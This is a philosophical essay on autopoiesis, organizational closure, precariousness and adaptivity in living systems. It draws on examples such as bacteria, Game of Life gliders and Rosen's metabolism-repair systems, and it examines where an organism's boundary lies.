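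Counting individuals therefore requires a spatial criterion, and Virgo (2019) moves some way towards this in *The necessity of extended autopoiesis*. He still holds that the organism is the network and that it reaches beyond the body. But he concludes that having a body is how living things solve the problem, faced by such networks, of staying separate from their surroundings and from other organisms and remaining particular individuals. *Autocatalysis, Autopoiesis, and the Opportunity Cost of Individuality* goes further and questions whether self-production needs a spatial boundary at all.

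### Two other replacements for the membrane

Paul Bourgine and John Stewart drop the membrane from the definition of autopoiesis. Instead, in Bourgine's wording, the network must make the components that rebuild it, and it must also regulate "the boundary conditions necessary for its ongoing existence". In mathematics, boundary conditions are the values at the edge of a system that its equations take as given, such as the temperature at the two ends of a metal bar. For a bacterium, they would include the acidity and salt concentration at its surface. A bacterium can regulate such conditions with a membrane that contains pumps, and arguably also by releasing an enzyme that raises the sugar concentration outside.

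Bourgine and Stewart also propose that the equations describing an autopoietic system are defined only within a certain domain of states, outside which the system no longer exists. This is a limit on conditions and has no location in space. *Matters of Life and Death in Computational Cell Biology* describes how to derive such limits for a glider, a small pattern that travels across the grid in Conway's Game of Life, where each square turns on or off according to how many of its neighbours are on. The derivation starts from the network of changes that keeps regenerating the glider and works out the conditions under which that network breaks down. The result separates surroundings the glider can survive from those it can't, even though the glider has no membrane.

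The proposal may be too broad. A candle flame melts and vaporizes its own fuel, draws in fresh air as its hot gases rise, and runs on reactive molecular fragments that make more such fragments. If that counts as regulating its boundary conditions, the flame is autopoietic. Otherwise, "regulates" must mean more than "maintains", and the definition leaves that further requirement unspecified. Counting the flame as autopoietic might not trouble Bourgine much, since he regards autopoiesis as insufficient for life.

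Pablo Razeto-Barry proposed a new definition of autopoiesis in *Autopoiesis 40 years Later. A Review and a Reformulation* (2012), and later applied the idea to the dispute about extended organisms. In *Are living beings extended autopoietic systems?* (2020), Villalobos and Razeto-Barry concede that the original theory gave the extended reading some basis, and blame its "excessively" disembodied spirit. They respond by including bodies in the definition. On their account, living beings are discrete bodies, and the environment surrounds them without being part of them. Living beings normally also belong to broader autopoietic systems that do include the environment.

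This seems the most natural description of *B. subtilis* on starch. The bacterium is the body, and the bacterium together with its amylase and the starch is a wider self-producing system. The description also solves the counting problem, because bodies can be counted even when their networks overlap. It is harder to apply to *Clostridium thermocellum*, a bacterium that digests cellulose with enzymes it can keep fastened to its surface. A fastened enzyme is presumably part of the body and a drifting one is not, although the cell made both and they do the same job. They are classified differently only because one is attached, which is a fact about cohesion and not about production. A defender of the extended view could add that the body itself is only the slowest-changing part of a process, so starting from bodies assumes what is in dispute.

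### A metabolism and a boundary that build each other

None of these proposals denies that in actual cells the chemistry makes the membrane and the membrane affects the chemistry. Agmon, Gates, Churavy and Beer (2016) simulated this relation using concentrations that vary across space, whereas the 1974 model tracked single particles on a grid. In their simulation, patches form in which a metabolism and a boundary maintain each other, and they treat such a patch as a minimal protocell.

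They then disturbed the protocells. Some disturbances destroyed a protocell. After others, it either repaired itself and returned to its earlier configuration (*robustness*) or settled into a different viable one (*plasticity*). By repeating this, they mapped the viable configurations and the possible moves between them. Agmon and colleagues define the *viability* of a configuration as its expected lifespan, which in the 2016 work means its average survival time under continuing disturbance.

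An invented example shows why this measure needs both properties. Suppose each disturbance has an 80 per cent chance of leaving configuration A unchanged, a 10 per cent chance of turning it into configuration B, and a 10 per cent chance of destroying it. Each disturbance has only a 5 per cent chance of destroying B and otherwise leaves it unchanged, so B lasts 1/0.05 = 20 disturbances on average. The average for A, *V*, satisfies *V* = 1 + 0.8*V* + 0.1 × 20, which gives *V* = 15. If the changes into B were fatal instead, A would last only 1/0.2 = 5 disturbances on average, so most of A's expected life comes from its ability to change into B.

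The related paper *Ontogeny and adaptivity in a model protocell* (2015) applied sequences of disturbances and tracked how the protocell's shape and the role of its environment changed. It also analysed a simple case in which a change of configuration increased viability through processes spread across space, with no separate mechanism controlling them. This supports Bourgine and Stewart a little, because it suggests that a system might improve its own conditions without having a regulator as a part.

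The simulations show that a boundary can do more than mark where the unit is. The same chemistry can settle into several spatial arrangements, and some last longer than others. The simulations do not show that a boundary is necessary. The modellers selected configurations in which metabolism and boundary build each other, so every protocell they measured had a boundary.

### Which boundary self-production fixes

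| Reading | Barrier | Region | Processes that belong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membrane required | The system makes it | Whatever the barrier encloses | Those within the barrier or at it |
| Extended network | The system makes a spatial boundary of some kind | The body, which marks the unit in space | All those in the loop of dependence, wherever they happen |
| Regulated conditions | Optional | Left open | Those that reproduce the network or regulate its conditions |
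| Discrete body | Needed only if the body needs one | The body | Those of the body, with others in a wider system |

Only the strict reading makes a single line serve as all three boundaries, and it does so by treating secreted amylase, an enzyme the bacterium can't live without, as waste. That seems a good enough reason to give up the strict reading. Self-production can still determine the region a bacterium occupies, because the bacterium's chemistry makes the membrane, and the membrane has a definite location. Which processes belong to the bacterium depends on how those processes rely on one another, and when bacteria share a patch of starch, that reliance may extend across a thousand cells.

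## What is organizational closure, and how does it differ from autopoiesis?

Which processes belong to a bacterium depends on how they rely on one another, and this idea can apply beyond chemistry. In *Principles of Biological Autonomy* (1979), which he wrote without Maturana, Varela treated this mutual reliance, or organizational closure, as the general concept and autopoiesis as one case of it. Thompson and the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo edited a new edition in 2025, with notes that link the text to later research. They have also given closure a definition that one can test on a network diagram.

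### Circular systems that do not make their parts

When someone watches a bird cross the sky, muscles turn the eyes, which changes the image on each retina. The retinas' signals change the activity of neurons in the brain, and those neurons drive the muscles. This process is as circular as a bacterium's metabolism, but no cell in the circle makes another. Each neuron builds its own proteins, and the cells pass only activity around the circle.

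In *Patterns of Life*, Varela argues that the constantly active nervous system keeps certain correlations between sensing and movement steady, so that the organism perceives and moves as a unit. He contrasts this unity with that of a cell, which has a spatial boundary.

Di Paolo and Thompson (2012), in *The Enactive Approach*, report that Varela found a similar logic in the immune system and hinted that it might extend to conversations. The immunologist Niels Jerne had proposed that antibodies bind to one another as well as to microbes, so that a rise in one antibody can stimulate or suppress the cells that make another. Immunologists now give this network less weight than Jerne did, but it illustrates how organizational closure can differ from autopoiesis, because an antibody that stimulates a cell does not supply the cell with parts.

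Varela could have called these systems autopoietic only by stretching "production" to cover any influence of one thing on another, so he defined a wider class, organizationally closed systems. According to the definition in Whitaker's *Encyclopaedia Autopoietica* (2003), the processes in such a system "recursively depend on each other in the generation and realization of the processes themselves" and make the system a unity "recognizable in the space (domain) in which the processes exist".

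Autopoiesis requires processes that produce the system's components, whereas organizational closure requires only that processes depend on one another, and the space they occur in need not be physical. *Closure, causal* (Mossio, 2013) explains that autopoiesis is then the form of closure found among molecules, where processes are related by material production. A bacterium is both organizationally closed and autopoietic, while a nervous system is only organizationally closed.

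The wider definition is less informative about boundaries. The chemistry that makes a bacterium's membrane also determines where the membrane is, but neural activity produces nothing comparable. The definition calls the unity "recognizable" without specifying who must recognize it or how. In a 1981 version that Whitaker quotes, Varela required the components to specify the unity's boundaries "as a cleavage from the background". This restores the boundary to the definition but doesn't explain what a boundary would be in a domain of neural activity.

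### The Closure Thesis

Varela's Closure Thesis is that every autonomous system is organizationally closed. Since he had already defined autonomous systems by their closure, this is close to true by definition. In an earlier, riskier version from 1978, Varela and the computer scientist Joseph Goguen claimed that every "system-whole" is organizationally closed. A system-whole is any system that an observer can distinguish by its stable properties. They argued from experience, since they thought that people who tried to explain why a system holds together had found circles of mutual influence where one might have expected a hierarchy.

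A billiard ball is hard to fit into this claim because it is stable and easy to distinguish, yet none of its parts renews any other. If we count molecules holding one another in place as closure, then nearly every solid object is organizationally closed, and the concept no longer separates a bacterium from a stone. The 1979 version avoids this difficulty because it covers only autonomous systems.

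The thesis works better as advice, and Varela and Goguen also offered it as a "methodological guideline". They recommended assuming that a system is closed, tracing its pathways one at a time, and then combining the circuits to see what stability they produce. On this view, an engineer who studies inputs and outputs fixes certain interactions for a purpose, which is one stage of the work.

### What "closed" means

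The word "closure" comes from algebra. A set is closed under an operation if applying the operation to its members always gives another member. The even numbers are closed under addition because the sum of two even numbers is always even, but the odd numbers are not, since 3 + 5 = 8. Some of Varela's later definitions stay close to this meaning. Mossio quotes one in which a system's operation has closure if the results of its action remain within the system. The Brains Blog's *The Enactive Approach* quotes another, from *The Embodied Mind* (1991), in which the results of a system's processes "are those processes themselves".

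Closure in these definitions does not mean isolation, just as it did not for autopoiesis. Taken literally, the definitions would exclude many living things. *E. coli* growing fast on glucose, for example, releases acetate into the broth, so not every result of its processes stays inside the bacterium. Varela and Goguen wrote that nobody could distinguish a system that did not interact with its environment. In 1997 Varela explained that by closure he meant recursion, in which processes act back on themselves.

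Mutual dependence is a stronger relation than algebraic closure, since the number 2 does not depend on the number 8 for its existence. Mossio traces the idea of mutual dependence back at least to Kant, who described organisms as systems whose parts are causes and effects of one another.

The terminology is just as unsettled. Whitaker's quotation of the Closure Thesis reads "organizationally closed", while Mossio's quotation from the same page of the same book reads "operationally closed". Thompson has used "organizational closure" for the abstract network of relations that defines a system and "operational closure" for the recurring processes that carry it out. Whitaker reserves "operational closure" for cases where the effects of the processes also stay within the network. In *The Creative Circle*, Varela applies the term to cells that join to form a larger organism. Di Paolo and Thompson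 use it for mutual dependence among processes, which is also what "organizational closure" usually means.

Rubin, Roli and colleagues (2026), in *Genealogies of organizational closure*, list eight related notions of closure that theorists proposed between 1952 and 2015. They complain that people often confuse organizational closure with feedback, recursive algorithms or self-organization. Closure requires processes that keep one another going, while feedback requires only that a result affects its own cause. In a heated room, the temperature and the thermostat's switch affect each other, but the room would still have a temperature without the thermostat.

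### Testing a network for closure

Di Paolo and Thompson turn this into a procedure. A scientist chooses some processes and interferes with them one at a time. If interfering with one makes another stop, she draws an arrow from the first to the second to show that the first *enables* the second. If the second merely changes, she draws no arrow. For example, changing an air conditioner's setting alters the temperature of a room, which is a contextual effect. Unplugging it stops the regulation of temperature, so the air conditioner's operation enables that regulation.

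A set of processes is closed if each one has at least one arrow coming from another process in the set and at least one arrow going to another process in the set. For *E. coli* on glucose, a much simplified network might look like this:

| Process | Enabled by | Enables |
|---|---|---|
| A: the membrane holds the cell's contents together | C | B |
| B: enzymes break down glucose | A, D | C, E |
| C: the cell makes lipids for the membrane | B | A |
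| D: glucose drifts up to the cell | None of these | B |
| E: acetate drifts away from the cell | B | None of these |

A, B and C form a closed set because A enables B, B enables C, and C enables A. D is outside because none of the others enables it. Glucose, for example, would be in the broth even if the bacterium were not. E is outside because it enables none of the others.

The loop still needs D. If glucose stops arriving, B stops, then C, and eventually A. Di Paolo and Thompson give the example of sunlight, which plants need for photosynthesis but do nothing to sustain. A process that a system needs belongs to the system only if it also depends on the system. This criterion is better than counting everything a system needs as part of it, because that would include the sun in every plant.

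Two bacteria in different ponds passed Virgo and colleagues' similar test as a single set, and the same thing happens here. Suppose a second bacterium in the broth contains two processes, P and Q, that enable each other. Then {P, Q} is closed, and so is {A, B, C, P, Q}, because combining closed sets always gives another closed set.

The result is odder if the second bacterium feeds on the acetate the first one releases. E then enables P, so it has an arrow going out to P as well as one coming in from B. The set {A, B, C, E, P, Q} is closed and includes the drifting acetate, even though nothing the acetate does helps keep it drifting.

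Both problems are solved by requiring strong connectedness, which means that a path of arrows leads from every process in the set to every other. {A, B, C} and {P, Q} each meet this requirement, but their union does not, with or without E, because no path leads from P back to A. If the set must also be as large as possible, every process on a loop belongs to exactly one system, though the bacteria on the patch of starch still merge.

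Di Paolo and Thompson accept that a closed network may prove larger than first thought, but reply that the original set is still closed. They are right, since discovering new arrows does not remove the old ones. But this shows only that the set is closed, not that it is the whole system. If we find that the second bacterium releases a vitamin the first one needs, the two largest closed sets merge, and the limit of the system moves although nothing in the broth has changed.

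### Who chooses the processes?

Experiments determine which processes depend on which, but a scientist first has to choose the processes to study. Di Paolo and Thompson grant that this choice is more or less arbitrary, but argue that the pattern of dependence among the chosen processes is not. A scientist who ignores the membrane will probably miss the cell's closure, just as someone who never looks through a telescope will miss Jupiter's moons.

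Two people can study the same processes, divide them differently, and disagree about which ones belong to the closed set. This is more troubling than ignoring a process, which is a fairly harmless mistake. Suppose the scientist records D and E as a single process, "exchange with the broth". If she stops the exchange, the enzymes have no glucose to break down. If she stops the enzymes, the exchange stops too, since no acetate leaves. The combined process has arrows both to and from the enzymes, so it joins the closed set, which now includes the arrival of glucose.

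A careful scientist would object that the two halves of this process should count as separate processes because they do not enable each other. That seems right, but the objection relies on a rule for choosing processes, which the definition does not contain. Di Paolo and Thompson say that closure is not arbitrary "if we observe it at the right level", but they do not say how to find that level.

Whether a relation is enabling or merely contextual can also depend on how the process is described. People's eyes keep moving in the dark, so sight does not enable eye movement in general, and a network containing only "seeing" and "moving the eyes" would not be closed. But the eyes usually can't follow a bird smoothly without an image of it, and if they stop following it, the bird soon leaves the field of view. Varela's claim about the nervous system is therefore easier to defend for specific patterns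 of activity than for seeing and moving in general.

Arrows also hold only in particular circumstances. Amylase enables *B. subtilis* to grow on starch, but the bacterium can grow without it if given plenty of glucose. Redundancy can hide arrows too. If two enzymes can do the same job, removing one stops nothing, so the scientist draws no arrow from it, although removing both might kill the cell.

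Closure can also be too easy to achieve. Di Paolo and Thompson give the example of cellular automata, grids like the Game of Life, where squares that keep one another in an unchanging state form a closed network. They therefore also require precariousness, meaning that the processes would stop without the network. Villalobos and Dewhurst (2017) argue in *Enactive autonomy in computational systems* that even a physical Turing machine, a very simple computer, is operationally closed.

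Varela and Goguen recognized part of the difficulty in 1978. They called the line between a system's own interactions and disturbances from outside "admittedly fuzzy", but thought it becomes perfectly clear once an observer fixes a criterion for distinguishing the system. Similarly, D is outside the bacterium in the table once the scientist has fixed the list of processes and chosen strong connectedness as the rule, but the arrows alone don't determine either choice.

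### Closure as an equation

Closure can also be written as X = F(X), where X is an organization and F(X) is what that organization brings about. A value that an operation leaves unchanged is called a *fixed point*, so a closed organization would be a fixed point of its own activity. Cosine, for example, has a fixed point at about 0.739. If someone types any number into a calculator set to radians and keeps pressing the cosine key, the display settles at that value.

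Varela approached self-reference through logic. The equation *x* = not-*x* has no solution if *x* must be either true or false, because each value implies the other. Varela extended the notation of George Spencer-Brown's *Laws of Form* (1969) with a third value, the autonomous state, which negation leaves unchanged. According to Whitaker, Varela and Goguen later found the extended notation logically sound but unwieldy. *Mathematical Work of Francisco Varela* points out that Varela took autonomous states as an axiom, and shows how to construct them instead. This is an improvement, since assuming that self-sustaining states exist doesn't explain how anything comes to sustain itself.

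For a network of arrows, let F(X) be the set of all processes that some member of X enables and that also enable some member of X. If the two bacteria do not feed each other, X = F(X) has exactly four solutions: {A, B, C}, {P, Q}, the two sets together, and the empty set. The equation therefore still does not determine how many systems there are, and the empty set adds the possibility that there are none.

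The same thing can happen with quantities. In an invented example, let *x* be the amount of membrane in a cell, with 1 as the normal amount. Each hour half the membrane decays, and the metabolism inside makes 0.625*x*²/(*x*² + 0.25) of new membrane. Production falls off steeply when there is little membrane, because the contents leak out. The amount after an hour is then

F(*x*) = 0.5*x* + 0.625*x*²/(*x*² + 0.25),

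and *x* = F(*x*) has three solutions: 0, 0.25 and 1. At 0 there is no cell. At 1 the cell is healthy, and it recovers from small losses. At 0.25 production exactly balances decay, but the slightest loss leads to collapse. All three solve the equation equally well, and one has to look at what happens near each of them to find out which would last.

Neither version of the equation includes space. *A heterogenetic theory of living systems*, which finds a fixed-point condition in several theories of closure, adds it. The unknown is a quantity φ with a value at every point of a flat region, like the concentration of a chemical in a dish. The boundary is the contour line along which φ equals a chosen threshold, and different equations govern φ on either side of it. Mathematicians call this a *free boundary* because its position is part of the solution. If the equations return φ unchanged, the contour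 stays where it is. The paper argues that a solution exists, though probably not a unique one.

This is closer to a self-produced boundary than a network of arrows is, because the boundary has a location and the field inside and outside determines it. But the modeller still chooses the threshold and decides that different equations apply on either side of it. In the 1974 model, a chain of particles created the difference between inside and outside by blocking the catalyst.

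X = F(X) also leaves out the material that a living system has to keep replacing. A pebble left alone satisfies the equation trivially because it doesn't change, although it makes nothing. The food supply is hidden in F, where the arrival of glucose is assumed. The equation also doesn't determine how many individuals there are, since two identical bacteria are solutions of the same equation and differ only in location.

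An organization that always returns exactly to itself never evolves, which is a further difficulty. *A heterogenetic theory of living systems* addresses this by letting the equations change slowly, so that closure can hold at every moment while the closed organization becomes a different one. The change may happen when a cell reproduces or during its life. Maturana and Varela held that a system that loses its organization becomes a different kind of thing, so they would have to say whether a bacterium that acquires a gene for a new enzyme has changed its organization or only its structure. The bacterium may satisfy a fixed-point equation both before and after acquiring the gene, but neither equation shows whether its organization has changed.

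## What do precariousness and adaptivity add?

Under Maturana and Varela's definition, a system is either autopoietic or not. Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, pointed out that this gives no grounds for calling one autopoietic system worse off than another. For example, a bacterium in rich broth and one a few hours from starvation are both autopoietic.

The gap mattered because Andreas Weber and Varela had argued in 2002 that a living system has purposes of its own, since it produces itself. Their argument belongs to the *enactive approach*, which treats cognition as something a living body does by interacting with its surroundings. But if the only standard is whether the system still exists, no system can fall short of it, because a living system always meets it and a dead one no longer exists.

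In the invented cell described earlier, the normal amount of membrane is 1 and the point of no return is 0.25. A cell that starts with 0.3 has about 0.32 an hour later and slowly recovers, while a cell that starts with 0.2 has about 0.19 an hour later and dwindles to nothing. Although the second cell will not survive, both are autopoietic, because in each the metabolism is making membrane and the membrane is holding the metabolism together.

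### Adaptivity

Di Paolo's remedy starts from the idea that a system can survive in some states and not in others, with a limit of viability between them. A system has *adaptivity* if, in at least some circumstances, when its state nears that limit, it distinguishes tendencies that lead towards the limit from tendencies that lead away from it and uses the distinction to turn the first kind into the second. Adaptivity requires more than robustness, since a cell with a large store of food may outlast a famine without detecting the shortage.

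Suppose the invented cell with 0.2 of membrane swims into richer broth, where it makes membrane a quarter faster. An hour later it has about 0.21, instead of the 0.19 it would have had if it had stayed, and it goes on to recover. The move lowered the point of no return from 0.25 to about 0.18, just below the 0.2 the cell already had, without itself adding any membrane. So the limit of viability depends partly on the surroundings, and a system that can change its surroundings can shift that limit.

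*E. coli* does something similar with sugar, although it can't steer. It swims in a fairly straight line for about a second, tumbles, and sets off again in a roughly random direction. Receptors on its surface bind certain sugars and amino acids, and slower chemical changes in the receptors record how much they bound a few seconds earlier. If the concentration has been rising, the bacterium delays its next tumble. Runs towards the sugar therefore last longer than runs away from it, and the bacterium drifts up the gradient.

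The receptors respond to the sugar and not to the state of the metabolism, so swimming towards sugar is a weaker case of adaptivity than it seems. In the 1960s the biochemist Julius Adler found that *E. coli* also swims towards some chemicals it can't use. A bacterium's receptors could keep it in a cloud of such a chemical while it starved.

Matthew Egbert and Di Paolo addressed this in a 2009 simulation, *Integrating Autopoiesis and Behavior*, by making a cell's movement depend on its metabolism. Such a cell doesn't need a special receptor for each useful or harmful chemical, because any chemical that speeds up or slows down its metabolism also changes its movement, even if the cell has never encountered that chemical before. Metabolism still has to affect movement in the right direction, since a cell that tumbled more when well fed would tend to leave places with plenty of food. The modeller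 can ensure this in a simulation, and natural selection does so in bacteria. The movement of *E. coli* also depends partly on its metabolism, because one of its receptors responds to changes in the reactions that supply its energy.

### Processes that run down

Adaptivity is useful only to a system that can fail. A process is *precarious* if it would run down or stop once the network sustaining it stopped. Many enactive writers now include precariousness in their definition of autonomy. *The Enactive Approach to Habits*, for example, cites a definition in which an autonomous system sustains an identity "under precarious circumstances".

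The precariousness condition is meant to exclude loops whose parts would persist without the loop. The stones of an arch form a loop because each helps to hold up the others, but they can last for centuries after the arch collapses. The enzymes of *E. coli* wear out, and without the network nothing replaces them.

Precariousness does not clearly exclude the arch, because closure concerns processes rather than things. If the process is a stone staying up, it stops as soon as the neighbouring stones go, which makes the arch precarious. *The theoretical foundations of enaction* (Beer and Di Paolo, 2023) helps clarify this by distinguishing systemic, processual and thermodynamic fragility.

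Systemic fragility belongs to the whole system, and Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul explain in *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles* that a system has it only if it emerges from a substrate into which it can decay. Processual fragility belongs to the individual processes, which need one another's support. Thermodynamic fragility comes from the need for a supply of energy. An arch has the first two kinds, because it can collapse into stones and each stone depends on its neighbours to stay up, but it lacks the third, because it stands without using energy. A bacterium and a candle flame are both fragile in all three ways, so precariousness can exclude the arch but not the flame.

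Beer and Di Paolo also argue that each type of fragility depends on which aspects of a system its definition fixes and which emerge. Only the emergent aspects can fall apart without upkeep. In the 1974 model, this includes the wall but not the catalyst, which the programmer fixed.

Their own example is the glider in the Game of Life, a pattern that emerges from fixed rules for turning squares on and off. Beer and colleagues later worked out exactly what a glider can survive. Its organization has 352 processes joined by 5,912 links of dependence. Of these, 32 depend on other processes but enable none, like the acetate that drifts away from a bacterium, so they fall outside the closed network.

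They then considered all 2⁷⁸ ways of filling the 78 squares that make up a glider's position and its near surroundings. About 1.44 × 10¹⁷ of these arrangements have a glider at the centre, but it lasts to the next step in only about 1.83 × 10¹⁴, or one in 786. In the rest, the glider exists but is certain to vanish, like the cell with 0.2 of its membrane. The count gives equal weight to every arrangement of the surrounding squares, so the low figure does not mean that gliders are short-lived in practice. On an empty grid, a glider travels forever. Gaul (2025) has since extended the work to a broader class of cellular automata.

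The result also bears on adaptivity. Beer and colleagues object to the idea that an organism senses its own viability limits. A glider's limits follow from its organization and the squares around it, and are not an additional part of the glider that it could detect. The same seems true of *E. coli*, which responds to sugar on its receptors and not to how close it is to death. Di Paolo's definition is compatible with this objection if it requires only that a system respond to something that usually accompanies the approach to a limit. This weaker requirement allows for the bacterium that starves among useless attractants.

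### Was precariousness there all along?

Long before Di Paolo, the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby proposed that an organism survives as long as certain essential variables, such as body temperature, stay within bounds. In the late 1940s he built a machine, the homeostat, to which he applied the same idea. Whenever a variable went out of bounds, the homeostat changed its own settings at random until the variable held steady. Ashby called this capacity *ultrastability*.

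In *Life After Ashby* (2010), Tom Froese and John Stewart argued that the theory of autopoiesis took over Ashby's framework, including its faults. Maturana and Varela call an autopoietic machine homeostatic and, like Ashby, treat the materials it is made of as irrelevant. If autopoiesis is only a kind of homeostasis, it cannot account for precariousness, because a homeostat's valves and magnets continue to exist even when the machine stops running.

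Maturana responded in 2011 with *Ultrastability ... Autopoiesis?*, and Bich and Arnellos (2012) defended the theory at greater length in *Autopoiesis, Autonomy, and Organizational Biology*. Bich and Arnellos first reject the claim that Ashby influenced the theory. In their view, the case for it rests on some shared terms and a couple of quotations, and when Maturana mentioned ultrastability in 1970, he was describing the nervous system, not the whole organism. They see closer similarities to the work of biologists such as Paul Weiss and Robert Rosen, who also asked how an organism keeps its form while its material changes.

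Their theoretical objection is stronger. Ashby described fixed components that change their states, whereas autopoiesis concerns components that the system itself makes, transforms and loses. Bich and Arnellos conclude that autopoiesis implies intrinsic instability, and that it can occur only where components can transform one another as molecules do, which limits the kinds of material that will work but doesn't require a particular one.

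They cite as a further parallel Weiss's inequality, according to which the variance of a whole system is much smaller than the sum of its parts' variances. The inequality does little to separate the two theories, because a house with a thermostat also satisfies it. Heat loss and heating both vary a great deal but largely cancel out, so the temperature varies much less. Weiss's distinction between the *operation* of parts and their *maintenance* separates the theories better, because a thermostat operates but maintains none of its parts.

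Bich and Arnellos make the stronger case about production. Continuous production would be unnecessary if the components lasted by themselves, so precariousness is arguably implicit in the original definition. But Bich and Arnellos agree with Froese and Stewart that the theory never developed its account of instability or of adaptive interaction. Adaptivity in particular does not follow from self-production, since a network could make all its own parts without changing its behavior as it neared collapse. Di Paolo and Thompson themselves call the later developments extensions of the original framework and "perhaps even departures" from it.

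### A point of view from which things matter

In *Mind in Life* (2007), Thompson makes the larger claim that an autonomous living system has a point of view from which things matter. Villalobos and Ward (2015) set out his reasoning in *Living Systems* before disputing it. Sucrose is present in the water whether or not anything lives there, but it is food only in relation to a metabolism that can use it. The bacterium therefore lives among things that are good or bad for it, although nothing in the water's chemistry is good or bad in itself.

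Enactive writers call this *sense-making*, and they regard its norms as intrinsic. Nobody chooses the amount of membrane below which a cell collapses, as a householder chooses the temperature setting of a thermostat.

Precariousness is supposed to explain why anything is at stake for the system, an idea that enactive writers took from the philosopher Hans Jonas. *Irruption Theory* quotes a passage that ties the purposes of living things to the permanent possibility of death. Froese (2017) argues in *Life is precious because it is precarious* that value lies in an individual's actively adapting when it could passively disintegrate. He grants that this will not satisfy anyone who wants a functionalist or logical solution. That is a large concession, because critics want to know what justifies the step from "the bacterium will stop without sugar" to "sugar is good for the bacterium".

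Xabier Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde built a definition of agency on these ideas in *Defining Agency* (2009). An agent, on their account, is an autonomous organization that adaptively regulates its coupling with its environment and thereby helps to sustain itself. They set three conditions:

- **Individuality.** The system must distinguish itself from its surroundings by its own activity. A robot vacuum cleaner fails, because its makers settled what belongs to it.
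- **Asymmetry of interaction.** The system must at least sometimes be the one that changes how it and its environment affect each other. A bacterium spends its own energy to tumble, but a dead one drifting in a current contributes nothing of the kind.
- **Norms.** The system must regulate its activity by a standard that the activity can meet or fail to meet. A muscle spasm comes from the organism and changes its relation to its surroundings, but the organism is not regulating anything by it.

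### Do norms follow from the dynamics?

Maturana rejected the premise because he held that living systems have no purposes. He also denied that self-determination sets them apart. As Villalobos and Ward explain, he thought that the structure of every physical system, living or not, determines how it responds to outside events. In one of his examples, pressing a button starts a tape recorder, but the recorder's construction determines what happens next.

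Villalobos and Ward also argue that a circle, unlike an arrow, has no beginning and doesn't point at anything. An organism's movements affect what it senses, and what it senses affects its movements, so its surroundings are just one link in a circle. Nothing about the circle makes the rest of it point at that link. They suggest that observers see the organism as directed towards its environment because that is where the observers are.

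Thompson could reply that a bacterium interacts with some features of the water and ignores others. Villalobos and Ward answer that a candle flame does this too. It needs oxygen and does not react with argon, yet nobody infers that it values oxygen. They say that if circularity and selectiveness produce a point of view only in combination, enactivists need to explain why.

The argument about circles works against closure alone, but precariousness adds an asymmetry between the bacterium and its surroundings. The bacterium would not last without sugar, whereas the sugar would remain in the broth without the bacterium. This difference is in the dynamics and doesn't depend on anyone's viewpoint. The flame is a harder case because it is also precarious, and the wax and air would outlast it too.

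Adaptivity does separate a flame from a bacterium. When oxygen runs low, a flame shrinks and goes out, while a bacterium can use its receptors and motors to change course before its metabolism fails. Villalobos and Ward expressly leave adaptivity out of their discussion, so their criticism doesn't apply to this reply. A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger is also adaptive in a loose sense, but unlike the bacterium, it doesn't produce its own parts.

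Their demand for an explanation still stands. Precariousness and adaptivity together show that some things help a system to continue and that the system acts accordingly. A norm in this modest sense is only a condition for the system's survival, and there is little to object to. *Pregnant Agencies* goes further and describes a living being as concerned with its existence, which none of the simulations supports. Barrett, in an extended abstract on enactive norms, asks whether the approach restores genuine teleology to biology or only explains its appearance in a more sophisticated way.

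Barrett also asks whether norms that only forbid are enough. Limits of viability are norms of this kind. They count against a bacterium staying where it will starve, but they don't favour either of two equally safe drops of broth.

### What happens to the boundary

Adding adaptivity does not change where the spatial boundary lies. Di Paolo's definition refers to a system's states and its relation with its environment, so it applies only if the system and environment are already distinct. Adaptivity concerns a limit among the system's states, which can move while the membrane stays in place.

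The membrane does acquire a new role. *Pregnant Agencies* describes precariousness as a tension between self-production and self-distinction, either of which would destroy the other if it went too far. Some chemical vesicles, for example, risk self-suffocation because the membrane that holds their contents together also keeps food out. *E. coli* can adjust this balance. In saltier surroundings, it makes more of a narrow type of outer-membrane pore and less of a wider type. The boundary stays in place, but what can cross it changes with the bacterium's circumstances.

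Precariousness is more awkward, because it might move the boundary inwards. Biochemists can extract the wall between *E. coli*'s two membranes whole by boiling the bacteria in detergent. The bacterium made this wall and needs it, but the wall outlasts the bacterium, like the stones of the arch. If only precarious things belong to the system, the wall is therefore excluded. But one could instead describe the wall as a process, the continual cutting and rebuilding that lets it grow with the cell. That process stops when the cell dies, so under this description the wall is included. The idea of precariousness doesn't determine which description to use.

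There are also reasons to move the boundary outwards. The philosopher Michael Wheeler argued that enactivism cannot allow cognition to extend beyond the body, because it treats life and mind as coextensive and the membrane as the limit of life. In *Extended Life*, Di Paolo (2010) agreed that enactivism and the extended mind are incompatible but rejected Wheeler's reasons. Elsewhere he used the example of insects that carry air under water. A backswimmer traps a film of air among fine hairs on its body, and oxygen from the water seeps into the film as the insect breathes. The film gradually shrinks, so the insect has to return to the surface to renew it.

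The insect and the film sustain each other, so the film already counts as part of the closed network under Di Paolo and Thompson's test. Adaptivity explains why the insect surfaces when its air runs low, but it does not make the film part of the insect, any more than swimming towards sugar makes the sugar part of a bacterium.

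## Can closure of constraints say what belongs to an organism?

If mutual support between processes is enough for membership, a backswimmer's film of air is part of the insect, and a scientist can change the result by dividing up the processes differently. The philosopher Alvaro Moreno and colleagues including Matteo Mossio, Maël Montévil and Leonardo Bich have looked for a stricter test. They separate the matter and energy that flow through an organism from the structures that direct the flow, and look for closure only among the structures. The American theoretical biologist Robert Rosen had drawn a similar line in 1958, before the term "autopoiesis" was coined.

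### Rosen's metabolism and repair

Rosen divided a metabolism into materials and the components that change them. Letelier, Marín and Mpodozis (2003), in *Autopoietic and (M,R) systems*, give the example of the enzyme hexokinase, which turns glucose and ATP into glucose phosphate and ADP and comes out unchanged. Hexokinase eventually wears out, so the cell needs a repair system to replace it. But the repair system wears out too, and adding another system to repair it only postpones the problem.

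Rosen's answer, the metabolism-repair or (M,R) system, uses three mappings:

- **Metabolism**, *f*, turns raw materials *A* into products *B*.
- **Repair**, Φ, uses a product *b* to rebuild metabolism, so Φ(*b*) = *f*.
- **Replication**, β, uses metabolism to rebuild repair, so β(*f*) = Φ.

Rosen showed that the regress can sometimes end because a product already in *B* does β's job. Everything that drives a process in the diagram is then also produced within it. In Aristotle's terms, glucose is the material cause of glucose phosphate and hexokinase is its efficient cause. Rosen concluded that organisms are closed to efficient causes, although their materials still come from outside.

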